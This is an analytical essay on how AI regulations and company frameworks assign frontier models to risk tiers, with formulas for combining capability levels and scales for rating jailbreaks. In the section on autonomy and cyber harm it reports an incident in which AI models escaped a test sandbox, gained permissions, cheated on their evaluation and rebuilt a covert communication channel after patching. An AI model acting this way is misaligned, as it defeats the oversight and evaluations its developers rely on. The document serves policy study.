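Only one of the seven criteria concerns test results. The Annex doesn't weight the criteria or set minimum scores, so the Commission has a lot of freedom in applying them. It could designate a small model with alarming results in cybersecurity, or a less capable one that many European businesses depend on. After six months, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

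In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026), AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy points out that a developer can arrange its training to stay under a compute threshold, and that better algorithms get more ability from the same compute. Later stages of training can also change what a model can do while using very little compute. Like Koessler and colleagues, she would use compute only as an initial screen, followed by evaluations and other evidence. The EU scheme has roughly that structure on paper, since the Commission can add models and providers can argue for exceptions. But a provider can usually tell which tier its model is in just by counting the operations used in training.

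### Risk tiers under the European code

The Act has no level above systemic risk, so a model just over the compute threshold has the same legal classification as the most capable model in the world. Finer grading comes from the Commission's voluntary code of practice, whose signatories must define their own "systemic risk tiers".

A company that signs the code writes tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached, so that the company considers the next step in advance. The company also sets out the safeguards it would need at each tier. It decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its evaluation results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin. The Commission doesn't supply the tiers, so two companies could test identical models and reach different conclusions while both complying with the code.

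METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for a hypothetical developer. The template's cybersecurity tier covers a model that could carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than the cost of hiring human experts. METR's test for this is whether the model can solve, half the time, offensive security challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

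To apply the test, a developer would collect challenges of different lengths, time experts on them, and find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model solves 60% of four-hour challenges and 40% of twelve-hour ones. If success falls by the same amount each time the length doubles, the 50% point is at about seven hours, just below the tier's threshold.

The safeguards come in two stages. Before developing a model that reaches the tier, the company must have security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced offensive abilities. It can send requests from everyone else to a weaker model. It must also monitor for criminal use, train the model to refuse harmful requests and filter its inputs and outputs.

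METR's test is much more precise than OpenAI's reference to "many" hardened systems, and outsiders could dispute the measurement. But a model could pass the test and still fail at a whole operation, because solving isolated challenges isn't the same as carrying out an attack, as Irregular's results for GPT-5.3-Codex showed. METR also leaves the cost condition out of the test, even though it is part of the tier's definition.

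METR couldn't find an equally clean measure for chemical and biological weapons. Its tier covers models that would significantly help non-experts cause more than 100 deaths. As reference points, METR uses three models (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) whose developers had already taken precautions because the models might have reached similar thresholds. A new model that scores about as well on the same kinds of test would be presumed to meet the tier unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, showed otherwise. This is practical, but it bases the threshold for other companies on these developers' uncertainty about their own models, since nobody had shown that the three models could give that much help.

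METR's tiers for loss of control vary in the same way. A model reaches the AI research tier if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles how fast researchers work. The tier for models able to sabotage safety-critical work inside an AI company has no score, only a list of outcomes such as disabling the company's monitoring.

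Companies don't have to adopt METR's template. METR says that the template's safeguards may not be enough for their tiers, and in November 2025 it added that it didn't believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels (METR, 2025). A company with a model like Astra would probably need a higher cybersecurity tier than METR's, because Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system suggest that it has already passed METR's.

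The code can also broaden the range of risks a company grades. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not track manipulation or loss of control as separate categories. A reader looking up an OpenAI model's tier may therefore need to check which document the tier comes from.

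### Executive Order 14409 and the "covered frontier model"

The US federal government assigns a label based on testing, but keeps the test secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, explain how the process works:

1. Agencies had 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
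2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting White House officials, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the defence department.
3. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it more broadly.
4. After that, the order envisages a narrow release to "trusted partners" chosen with the government's help, before any general release.

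Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly rules out treating their participation as a licensing scheme, but they can't opt out of the label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who told developers, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA may or may not tell a developer how it has assessed a model.

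An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks said 30 days would let companies take part without delaying new models. Thirty days isn't much time for a serious assessment. OpenAI, with full access to its own model and staff who knew it well, took 25 days to get from announcing that Astra might be Critical to deciding that it was.

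The order contains no penalty for refusing, but a company could still doubt how voluntary the process is. De Mooy reports that in the eight weeks after the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

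The White House finalised the framework by the beginning of August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in September the White House still hadn't published it or said when it would. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say which companies took part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive". But outsiders can't tell whether the NSA designated Astra, or whether the NSA's threshold is close to OpenAI's Critical level.

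Participation was still voluntary in mid-November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or deploying substantially modified versions. The NSA would check whether the models could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons or serious cyber threats. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

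Under that bill, an evaluation result could delay a release by law. Much would depend on how the Commerce Department, which would write the detailed regulations, defined a covered model.

### Secret tests and published thresholds

There are good reasons to keep a cybersecurity benchmark secret. Public tasks can end up in training data, as OpenAI feared had happened with ExploitBench, and a high score is then weak evidence of real ability. An NSA test might also use attack methods or software flaws that the agency doesn't want rivals to learn about. A foreign government could even learn something from the passing mark about which attacks American officials fear.

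De Mooy thinks security review before release is reasonable in principle and that some technical detail should stay classified, but she objects that the government has kept the threshold secret along with the test. Export control officials have for decades published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels that bring a product under the rules, while keeping their assessment methods classified. She wants an equivalent for AI, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will face review.

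The comparison with encryption is imperfect, because a model's hacking ability can't be read from its design the way a key's length can be read from a product's specification. A public threshold in words could be as vague as OpenAI's, and a score on a named benchmark would mean little to developers who couldn't see the benchmark. As a compromise, the government could set a threshold like METR's eight-hour tier, publishing how long the challenges take humans and the success rate that triggers designation, but keeping the challenges secret. Developers could then build their own challenges and get a fair idea of whether their models would be designated. They would be measuring the same thing as the NSA, though their estimates would sometimes differ from its results.

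The NSA could misapply the threshold even if it were published. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Liu proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure facilities and contracts with the defence department, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would test. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessment would add time to a process that is already short, but it would provide a check on the NSA without revealing the test to the public.

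De Mooy would go further and give developers written reasons, a way to appeal and a default right to release when the review period ends. She also wants yearly public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. The government could do all of this without disclosing any test questions. The case for secrecy is strong for the test tasks but weak for most other details, including the general level of ability that brings a model under review.

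### California, New York and Illinois

State legislators chose triggers that a developer can check for itself. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and the total includes operations from later training of the same model. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

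Tiers based on revenue classify companies rather than models, because revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The heavier duties apply to a large company even if its model turns out to be harmless, but not to a small company with a very capable model. Legislators still had a reason to use revenue, since a large company can more easily afford the staff and paperwork.

The statute requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and how it uses the results to choose safeguards. Before it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. If it tests two models trained with the same compute and finds that only one can automate cyberattacks, its duties under the statute are the same for both, so any difference in safeguards has to come from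 the company's own framework.

Evaluations still have some legal force in California, because the state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. If the company has promised that a certain test result will delay a release, ignoring that result could break the law. The company can change its framework, but it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. This partly addresses the vagueness SaferAI found in company frameworks, but it also gives companies a legal reason to keep their promises vague.

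Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this division of labour in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. This is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. *Trust but Verify* also acknowledges that California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models. Without them, the state can verify that a company published a test result but will struggle to judge whether the test was sound.

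SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that used training cost as well as compute. It later amended the act to follow California's definitions closely, including the revenue test. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of all three states' laws. It supports starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair argument against writing today's benchmarks into a statute, but it is less persuasive against letting a regulator set capability thresholds and revise them every year.

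Congress could still override state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was revising a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state AI laws that are less strict. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Commenting in June on an earlier federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that Congress could override state laws quickly while the federal evaluation methods meant to replace them took years to build.

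### A proposed national hazard scale

In November 2026 a short proposal called *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) began to circulate in Washington. Its central idea is that the government, not the companies, should define the tiers. The document has no named author, sponsor or bill number, so it is best read as an outline for legislation, with no legal force.

Under the proposal, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common scale of AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own required safeguards. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners with full access to facilities and models would work inside the leading companies to check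 that each model's safeguards matched its level. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability and penalties.

The proposal is based on two existing systems for classifying risk. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm would spread if the material escaped. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets four biosafety levels, each with its own set of laboratory precautions. Experts assign work on an organism to a level based on how easily the organism infects people, how ill it makes them and whether a treatment exists.

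AI resembles the biological case more than the nuclear one. An inspector can measure plutonium, and physicists know how much harm a given amount could do. There is no comparable measurement of a model's ability to help an attacker, so evaluators rely on judgement, as biosafety experts do. But biosafety experts usually judge organisms that laboratories have studied for years, while a new frontier model may arrive every few months.

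The timetable is the harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, let alone loss of control. It also criticised the earlier framework for leaving a government centre to develop those methods later, together with the companies whose models the centre would measure. Agencies could probably describe hazard levels in six months, but finding tests that reliably place a model in one of them would take longer. Until then, the embedded examiners would have to use much the same judgement that companies use now.

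A common scale would still be an improvement, because an examiner could have checked OpenAI's release of Astra against a standard the company hadn't written. China has also moved towards official grading. In September 2026, National Technical Committee 260, a Chinese standards body, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which includes an appendix of principles for grading AI safety risks.

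### Which schemes depend on evaluations

| Scheme | What puts a model in the tier | Can a test result change the tier? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Usually training compute above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Yes, through a successful challenge or a Commission designation | Binding duties to evaluate the model and reduce risk |
| European code of practice | Capability tiers that each signatory defines | Yes | The safeguards the signatory set for that tier |
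| Executive Order 14409 | A classified cyber benchmark and the NSA director's decision | Yes, the test is the basis for the label | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |
| California's SB 53 | Compute above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus the developer's revenue for the heavier duties | No, except within the company's own framework | Binding duties to publish and report |
| Proposed hazard scale | Government hazard levels, not yet written | Yes, if reliable tests exist | Mandatory safeguards and embedded examiners |

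Executive Order 14409 depends most directly on evaluations, but a developer can refuse to act on the results. California and the EU impose binding duties, but a developer can usually work out which ones apply without running any capability tests. This is probably because a legislature that wants to fine a company needs a trigger that the company can identify in advance and a court can verify, and capability tests don't yet provide one.

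The European code comes closest to combining test-based safeguards with binding law. A signatory's test results determine its safeguards, and the AI Act's duties are binding whether or not a company signs the code. But the company still chooses the thresholds. No scheme yet combines a capability threshold set by government, a published account of how testers measure that capability, and safeguards that a company must adopt when its model crosses the threshold.

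## How further capabilities raise a tier

AI models often have several dangerous capabilities. OpenAI assesses each area separately, as it did with Astra. This works well when a safeguard covers only one danger, as a filter for biology questions does. It works less well for safeguards that cover the whole model, such as protecting the weights from theft, and it can miss dangers that arise only when a model has two abilities in combination. For those cases, a developer or regulator needs a rule that combines the levels for separate areas into one tier.

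### Four ways to combine levels

Suppose evaluators rate a model from 0 to 3 in three areas and give it 2 for cyber skill (c), 1 for biology (b) and 2 for autonomy (a), its ability to carry out long tasks without supervision.

The simplest rule gives the model the highest level it has in any area:

T = max(c, b, a)

The invented model gets max(2, 1, 2) = 2. Evaluators can apply this rule without deciding how much hacking matters compared with biology, and a developer can't use low levels in some areas to offset a high one elsewhere. But a model at level 2 in all three areas gets the same tier as a model at level 2 in one area and 0 in the others.

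A points system multiplies each level by a weight for its importance and adds the results to a base score B:

S = B + w₁c + w₂b + w₃a

With a base score of 0 and weights of 1, the invented model gets 5. If cyber skill and autonomy count double, it gets 9. Converting these totals into tiers also requires a minimum score for each tier. In a plain sum, the step from 0 to 1 counts as much as the step from 2 to 3, and points in one area can substitute for points in another. Three abilities at level 1 then count as much as one at level 3, which is hard to defend if level 3 means that a model can attack infrastructure unaided.

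A combination rule reserves a higher tier for models with several strong capabilities. In one version, with tier 3 as the maximum:

T = max(c, b, a) + 1 if at least two levels are 2 or more; otherwise T = max(c, b, a)

This puts the invented model in tier 3. But one doubtful test can change the result. If evaluators had rated the model's autonomy 1 instead of 2, it would be in tier 2. The rule also treats every pair of abilities alike, whether or not the two make each other more dangerous.

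Finally, experts can raise a calculated tier T₀ to the tier J that they think the model deserves:

T = max(T₀, J)

If the highest-level rule puts a model in tier 2 and the experts think it belongs in tier 3, it goes into tier 3. Experts can respond to dangers that nobody thought to put in the formula. But two panels may disagree about the same model, and a panel that works for the developer has a reason not to raise the tier.

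Other invented models show how far the three calculated rules differ. The sums run from 0 to 9, so they can be compared with each other but not with the tiers.

| Cyber, biology, autonomy | Highest level | Plain sum | Two at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

How well a rule works depends largely on whether the capabilities lead to separate harms or contribute to the same one. Suppose each level represents ten times the expected harm of the level below, with level 2 at $100 million a year and level 3 at $1 billion. A model with two unrelated dangers at level 2 adds $200 million a year, which is much closer to level 2 than to level 3, so the highest-level rule is nearly right in that case.

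Now suppose that one ability makes attacks ten times as frequent and another makes each of those attacks ten times as damaging. Together they multiply the harm by 100, which raises it two levels. Adding levels on a scale like this multiplies the harms, so it suits abilities that reinforce each other but greatly overstates the danger from unrelated ones. In the invented model, cyber skill and biology are mostly separate dangers, while autonomy could make either worse.

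### Sources of risk in the European code

Companies that sign the European code of practice must consider a model's capabilities together with its propensities and deployment conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The code has no formula for combining these sources of risk, and adding up points across its 37 entries would work badly because many sources matter only in combination. For example, a model needs both access to software tools and the skill to use them before either adds much risk. A company would do better to assess each route to harm separately, asking whether the model has the necessary ability, whether the model or its user would try, and whether the deployment would let them. If one of these is missing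 altogether, high levels on the other two shouldn't raise the tier for that route.

### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, based a set of tiers on combinations in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). It counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree:

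T = A + G + I

A, G and I stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. Each is 1 if the system is strong in that property and 0 if it isn't.

- A system has strong autonomy if it can perform tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars qualify but GPT-4 doesn't.
- It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies but self-driving cars don't.
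- It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts on the tasks it does best. A general model has to do so across a broad range of tasks.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, but it is in Tier 1 because it is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3 is also in Tier 1, because it was general but unreliable. OpenAI's o3, a later model that could answer doctoral-level science questions, is in Tier 2.

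| Tier | What puts a system in it | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two | Registration | Official approval of an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
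| 4 | More than 10<sup>27</sup> operations in training, or 10<sup>20</sup> a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ban in Tier 4 would last until countries agreed to lift the limit on compute.

The Institute looks at combinations because systems with all three properties would be the least predictable and the hardest to control. Each added property makes the duties much stricter, from an audit to a numerical limit on risk and then to a mathematical proof, so the Institute in effect treats the full combination as far more dangerous than its parts.

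The count is easy to follow but leaves out which tasks a system can do. A narrow program with expert skill at designing viruses would be in Tier 1, along with AlphaFold and GPT-3. The count also has no intermediate levels, so the intelligence of a model just short of expert ability adds nothing to its count.

The tiers probably no longer separate the leading models well. Astra can work through long attacks and solve hard problems in several fields, so it and its main rivals would probably meet all three definitions. Their developers would then need formal proof that they could control the models. The Institute expected such proofs to depend on progress in using AI to write them.

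### Company thresholds that require two abilities

Some companies require a combination within a single area of risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cybersecurity thresholds of the Forum's members, which are leading AI developers. To reach Amazon's, a model must help a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value flaws and also automate the development and use of exploits for them. If each ability had its own level, the weaker one would decide:

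T = min(discovery, automation)

If a tier requires both discovery and automation, the lower of the two levels sets the tier, so a model at level 3 for discovery and level 1 for automation would get 1. If either capability is enough, the higher level sets the tier, and the same model would get 3. Anthropic's wording covered models that could "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, so either ability could be enough.

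Requiring a model to be able to both find a flaw and write the exploit makes sense if the likely attacker has little skill and needs the model to do everything. An experienced team could take a flaw the model found and write the exploit itself. The Frontier Model Forum observes that company frameworks generally have no thresholds for how highly skilled, well-funded groups might use AI. A model can fall below a threshold that requires both abilities and still give such a group the one it lacks.

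### Two draft scales for rating jailbreaks

Researchers who rate jailbreaks also have to turn several scores into one level. Their scales rate jailbreaks rather than models, but the way they combine scores is instructive for setting model tiers.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, uses a weighted sum:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of AI vendors affected, M the share of models affected, R the share of subject areas to which the jailbreak can be adapted, and F the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works in 2 of 3 subject areas and has a fidelity of 80%, which gives a score of 6.95. If its fidelity were zero, the output would presumably be useless, but the other terms would still add up to 4.55.

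Anthropic avoided that kind of result in a draft it published in July 2026. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many tasks and targets it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
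- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain it

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers add the four scores and convert the total into a starting level:

Starting level = band(gain + breadth + ease + discoverability)

Suppose one jailbreak scores 3, 1, 1 and 0 on the four axes, and another scores 1, 1, 2 and 1. Both total 5 and start at the same level, although the first gives attackers much more. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero for gain and is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Above zero, a high score on one axis can still make up for a low score on another. Whether gain is scored 0 or 1 also matters a lot, because the second jailbreak would drop to CJS-0 if its gain fell to zero.

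To keep the axes separate, Anthropic defines capability gain in terms of hacking expertise and ease of weaponization in terms of expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that produces expert-level attacks but takes great skill to operate therefore scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. The separate definitions make it less likely that one advantage will be counted twice.

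Reviewers may raise the starting level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons for raising it. A jailbreak may have produced something severe enough to need a response on its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something basic about the model that will take a long time to fix. Or it may combine with other unresolved findings to create a materially worse risk, which a summed score can't reflect because reviewers score each jailbreak separately.

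The one-way rule prevents a company from lowering a result after the calculation. But the same reviewers choose the scores used in the calculation, so they could still reach a lower level by scoring one axis leniently. The rule would be more convincing if outsiders assigned some of the scores.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each point on an axis also stood for a multiple, adding points would mean multiplying the factors. That would be reasonable for breadth and ease of use, because a jailbreak that works on many targets does more damage when many people can use it.

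In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a similar draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Reviewers add the scores for a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling. One way to write this is:

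R = min(ceiling, max(floor, gain + scope + deployment + discovery))

The gain score determines the floor and ceiling for the total. Suppose, with invented limits, that a gain of 1 caps the total at 6 and a gain of 3 guarantees at least 6. A jailbreak scoring 1 for gain and 3 on each of the other three factors would drop from 10 to 6, however easy it was to find and use. One scoring 3 for gain and 0 on the rest would rise from 3 to 6. The ceiling fixes a weakness in Anthropic's draft, where a jailbreak with a small gain can still get a high total.

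The ceiling makes the gain score even more important, but the score's definition has a problem. As Tom's Hardware describes it, a 0 means that the jailbreak offers nothing beyond what existing tools can do, while a 3 means that the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. Because these are different comparisons, a jailbreak that removed every safeguard from a weak model might qualify for both scores.

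Scope may also overlap with gain. According to Tom's Hardware, scope depends on how many unrelated kinds of cyberattack the jailbreak works for. Kumari, in *Explained* (2026), describes scope as how "broad or powerful" the unlocked capability is. If reviewers counted power under both scope and gain, the same capability would raise the total twice. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

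Tiers for models could use limits of this kind. Autonomy might raise the cyber tier by one step at most, and not at all if the model had no useful cyber skill. The limits would have to differ between harms. Autonomy is one of the main dangers in loss of control, so a model with high autonomy and no cyber skill shouldn't automatically get a zero for that harm.

### Why autonomy may multiply cyber harm

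Cyber skill and autonomy affect different parts of the expected-harm calculation N × P × h that Anterola and colleagues use. Skill mainly raises P, the probability that an attack succeeds. Autonomy can raise N, the number of attempts, because attackers no longer need a person to run each one. The extra harm from raising both is

h × (P × ΔN + N × ΔP + ΔN × ΔP)

where ΔN and ΔP are the increases. The last term is the interaction, and it is zero if the model raises only one of the two.

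In the earlier invented case, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success cause $20 million of harm. If skill doubles the success rate, harm rises by $20 million. If autonomy triples the attempts, it rises by $40 million. With both, 3,000 attempts succeed 4% of the time and cause $120 million of harm, an increase of $100 million. The separate increases add up to only $60 million. The other $40 million comes from the interaction, because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

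There are good practical reasons to expect something like this. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the skill and availability of human operators limit AI-assisted attacks, while an autonomous system could work continuously and against many targets at once. Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex are consistent with this, since the model had useful skills but couldn't finish a full attack scenario.

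The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest real case. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) describes it as an example of dangerous capability and loss of control "multiplying risk". OpenAI's models used an unknown flaw to escape their isolated environment, gained higher permissions, moved between systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation they were taking.

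All three kinds of risk source in the European code contributed to the attack. The models had the skill to break in and enough autonomy to carry out a long operation. They also tended to cheat, and the test environment had a way out. CSIS cites a timeline in which, weeks before the attack, models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheating. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, agents rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the attack.

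The incident shows that these factors can be dangerous together, but one case can't show whether their effects multiply or add. Comparing successive models doesn't settle the question either, because cyber skill and autonomy have improved together. CSIS cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models complete on their own has been doubling every few months.

A better experiment would vary the two abilities separately. Researchers could test a model with and without extra cyber training, and with and without the software that lets it work for days, then count the completed attacks in each of the four conditions. If the two abilities reinforce each other, having both should increase completed attacks by more than the sum of the separate increases.

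Autonomy probably adds less in biology, where people still have to handle materials and run experiments. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task.

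Better planning may not lead to many more successes if a later step is likely to fail. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of planning a project correctly from 20% to 80%, but the attacker has only a 1% chance of completing the laboratory work. The overall chance of success rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. If the remaining steps had a 50% chance of success, as they might in an attack carried out entirely online, the overall chance would rise from 10% to 40%. The model quadruples the chance in both cases, but the absolute increase is 50 times larger online. The smaller increase could still matter if each success might kill thousands of people.

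The limit also depends on who is using the model. In August 2026, researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made and tested nearly 300 and found 16 that worked. They already had the expertise and the laboratory to use the AI's designs at once. A novice with the same designs would still have needed both to make a working virus.

Helping many people a little can matter as much as helping one person a lot. The Forum leaves open how to compare a model that helps a large population of novices with one that helps a single actor carry out a large attack. If 10,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 10, the same as for 20 skilled attackers with a 50% chance each. A threshold based on how much one person gains might miss the risk from the novices. Autonomy makes the novice scenario more likely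 because each novice has less to do.

Defenders can use autonomy too. After the break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Faster responses could reduce the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does, so counting only attackers' use of autonomy may overstate its net effect.

A combination rule should therefore list which pairs of capabilities raise the tier. Cyber skill and autonomy at level 2 would move the invented model from tier 2 to tier 3, but cyber skill and biology at level 2 wouldn't unless someone could describe an attack that needed both. Biology and autonomy might qualify once a model could operate laboratory equipment. Moving up one tier is a guess until someone measures how the capabilities interact, and it would be too much if the people who defined cyber level 2 had already assumed that the model could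 work alone.

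## Whether a capability the base tier assumes should count again

Double counting means letting one capability raise a model's assessed risk twice for the same harm. Suppose the people who defined a cyber tier assumed a model that attacks networks on its own, and chose safeguards to match. Evaluators who then move a model up a tier because it can work on its own are counting again an ability it needed to enter the original tier. Ignoring every assumed capability would avoid this, but would also hide the difference between a model that barely has the ability and one that has far more of it than expected. The excess-only rule addresses both problems by counting only the amount by which a capability exceeds the level the base tier assumes.

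### Cyber tiers that already assume autonomy

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the High threshold for cybersecurity by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI's concern is that automation could greatly increase the volume of existing attacks. OpenAI also studies "long-range autonomy" as a separate area, defining it as the ability to carry out a long enough sequence of actions to realise a High threat model, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model that can automate a whole cyber operation has that ability almost by definition, so a scheme that gave points for High cyber skill and more points for long-range autonomy would probably count that autonomy twice.

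OpenAI doesn't add points in this way. Long-range autonomy is one of its research categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds. Its framework instead requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked area.

An early draft of METR's sample framework has the same overlap. Its cyber tier covers a model that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks" with the sophistication and scale of a state's operations. METR justifies the tier by saying that automating work now done by skilled teams could dramatically increase the frequency and scale of destructive attacks. Evaluators would give extra points for autonomy mainly because of the same increase in frequency.

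Some cyber tiers don't assume autonomy. Microsoft's High cyber tier, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers a model that gives a low-to-medium-skilled person meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. That person may still be running the attack. Microsoft grades "advanced autonomy" separately, so a high autonomy grade can add a capability that the cyber tier doesn't assume.

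| Framework | What the cyber tier describes | Does it assume autonomy? | Where else autonomy appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High | Automating whole operations, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Yes for whole operations, less clearly for discovery and exploitation | Long-range autonomy, a research category |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, Tier 3 | Exploiting unknown flaws without human intervention, or running new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Yes | The loss-of-control tiers |
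| METR's early draft | Autonomous attacks at the level of a state's operations | Yes | The tier for automated AI research |
| Microsoft, High | Meaningful help for a low-to-medium-skilled attacker | Not explicitly | The advanced autonomy levels |

A further difficulty is that OpenAI's definition uses "or", so a model can reach High by meeting only one part of it. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the attack scenarios in Irregular's test, so if it belonged at High at all, it was probably because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. If a later version learned to run whole operations, that ability would be new, even though the tier's definition already includes it. Evaluators therefore need to know which part of the definition a model met before they can say which capabilities its tier assumed.

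### Exclusion rules in published frameworks

Neither OpenAI's tier definitions nor the thresholds in METR's December 2025 collection include a general rule against counting a capability again when the base tier already assumes it. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced their policies in that collection, and a newer version could contain such a rule. No developer has published experience of using one, so the arguments for and against it rest on reasoning.

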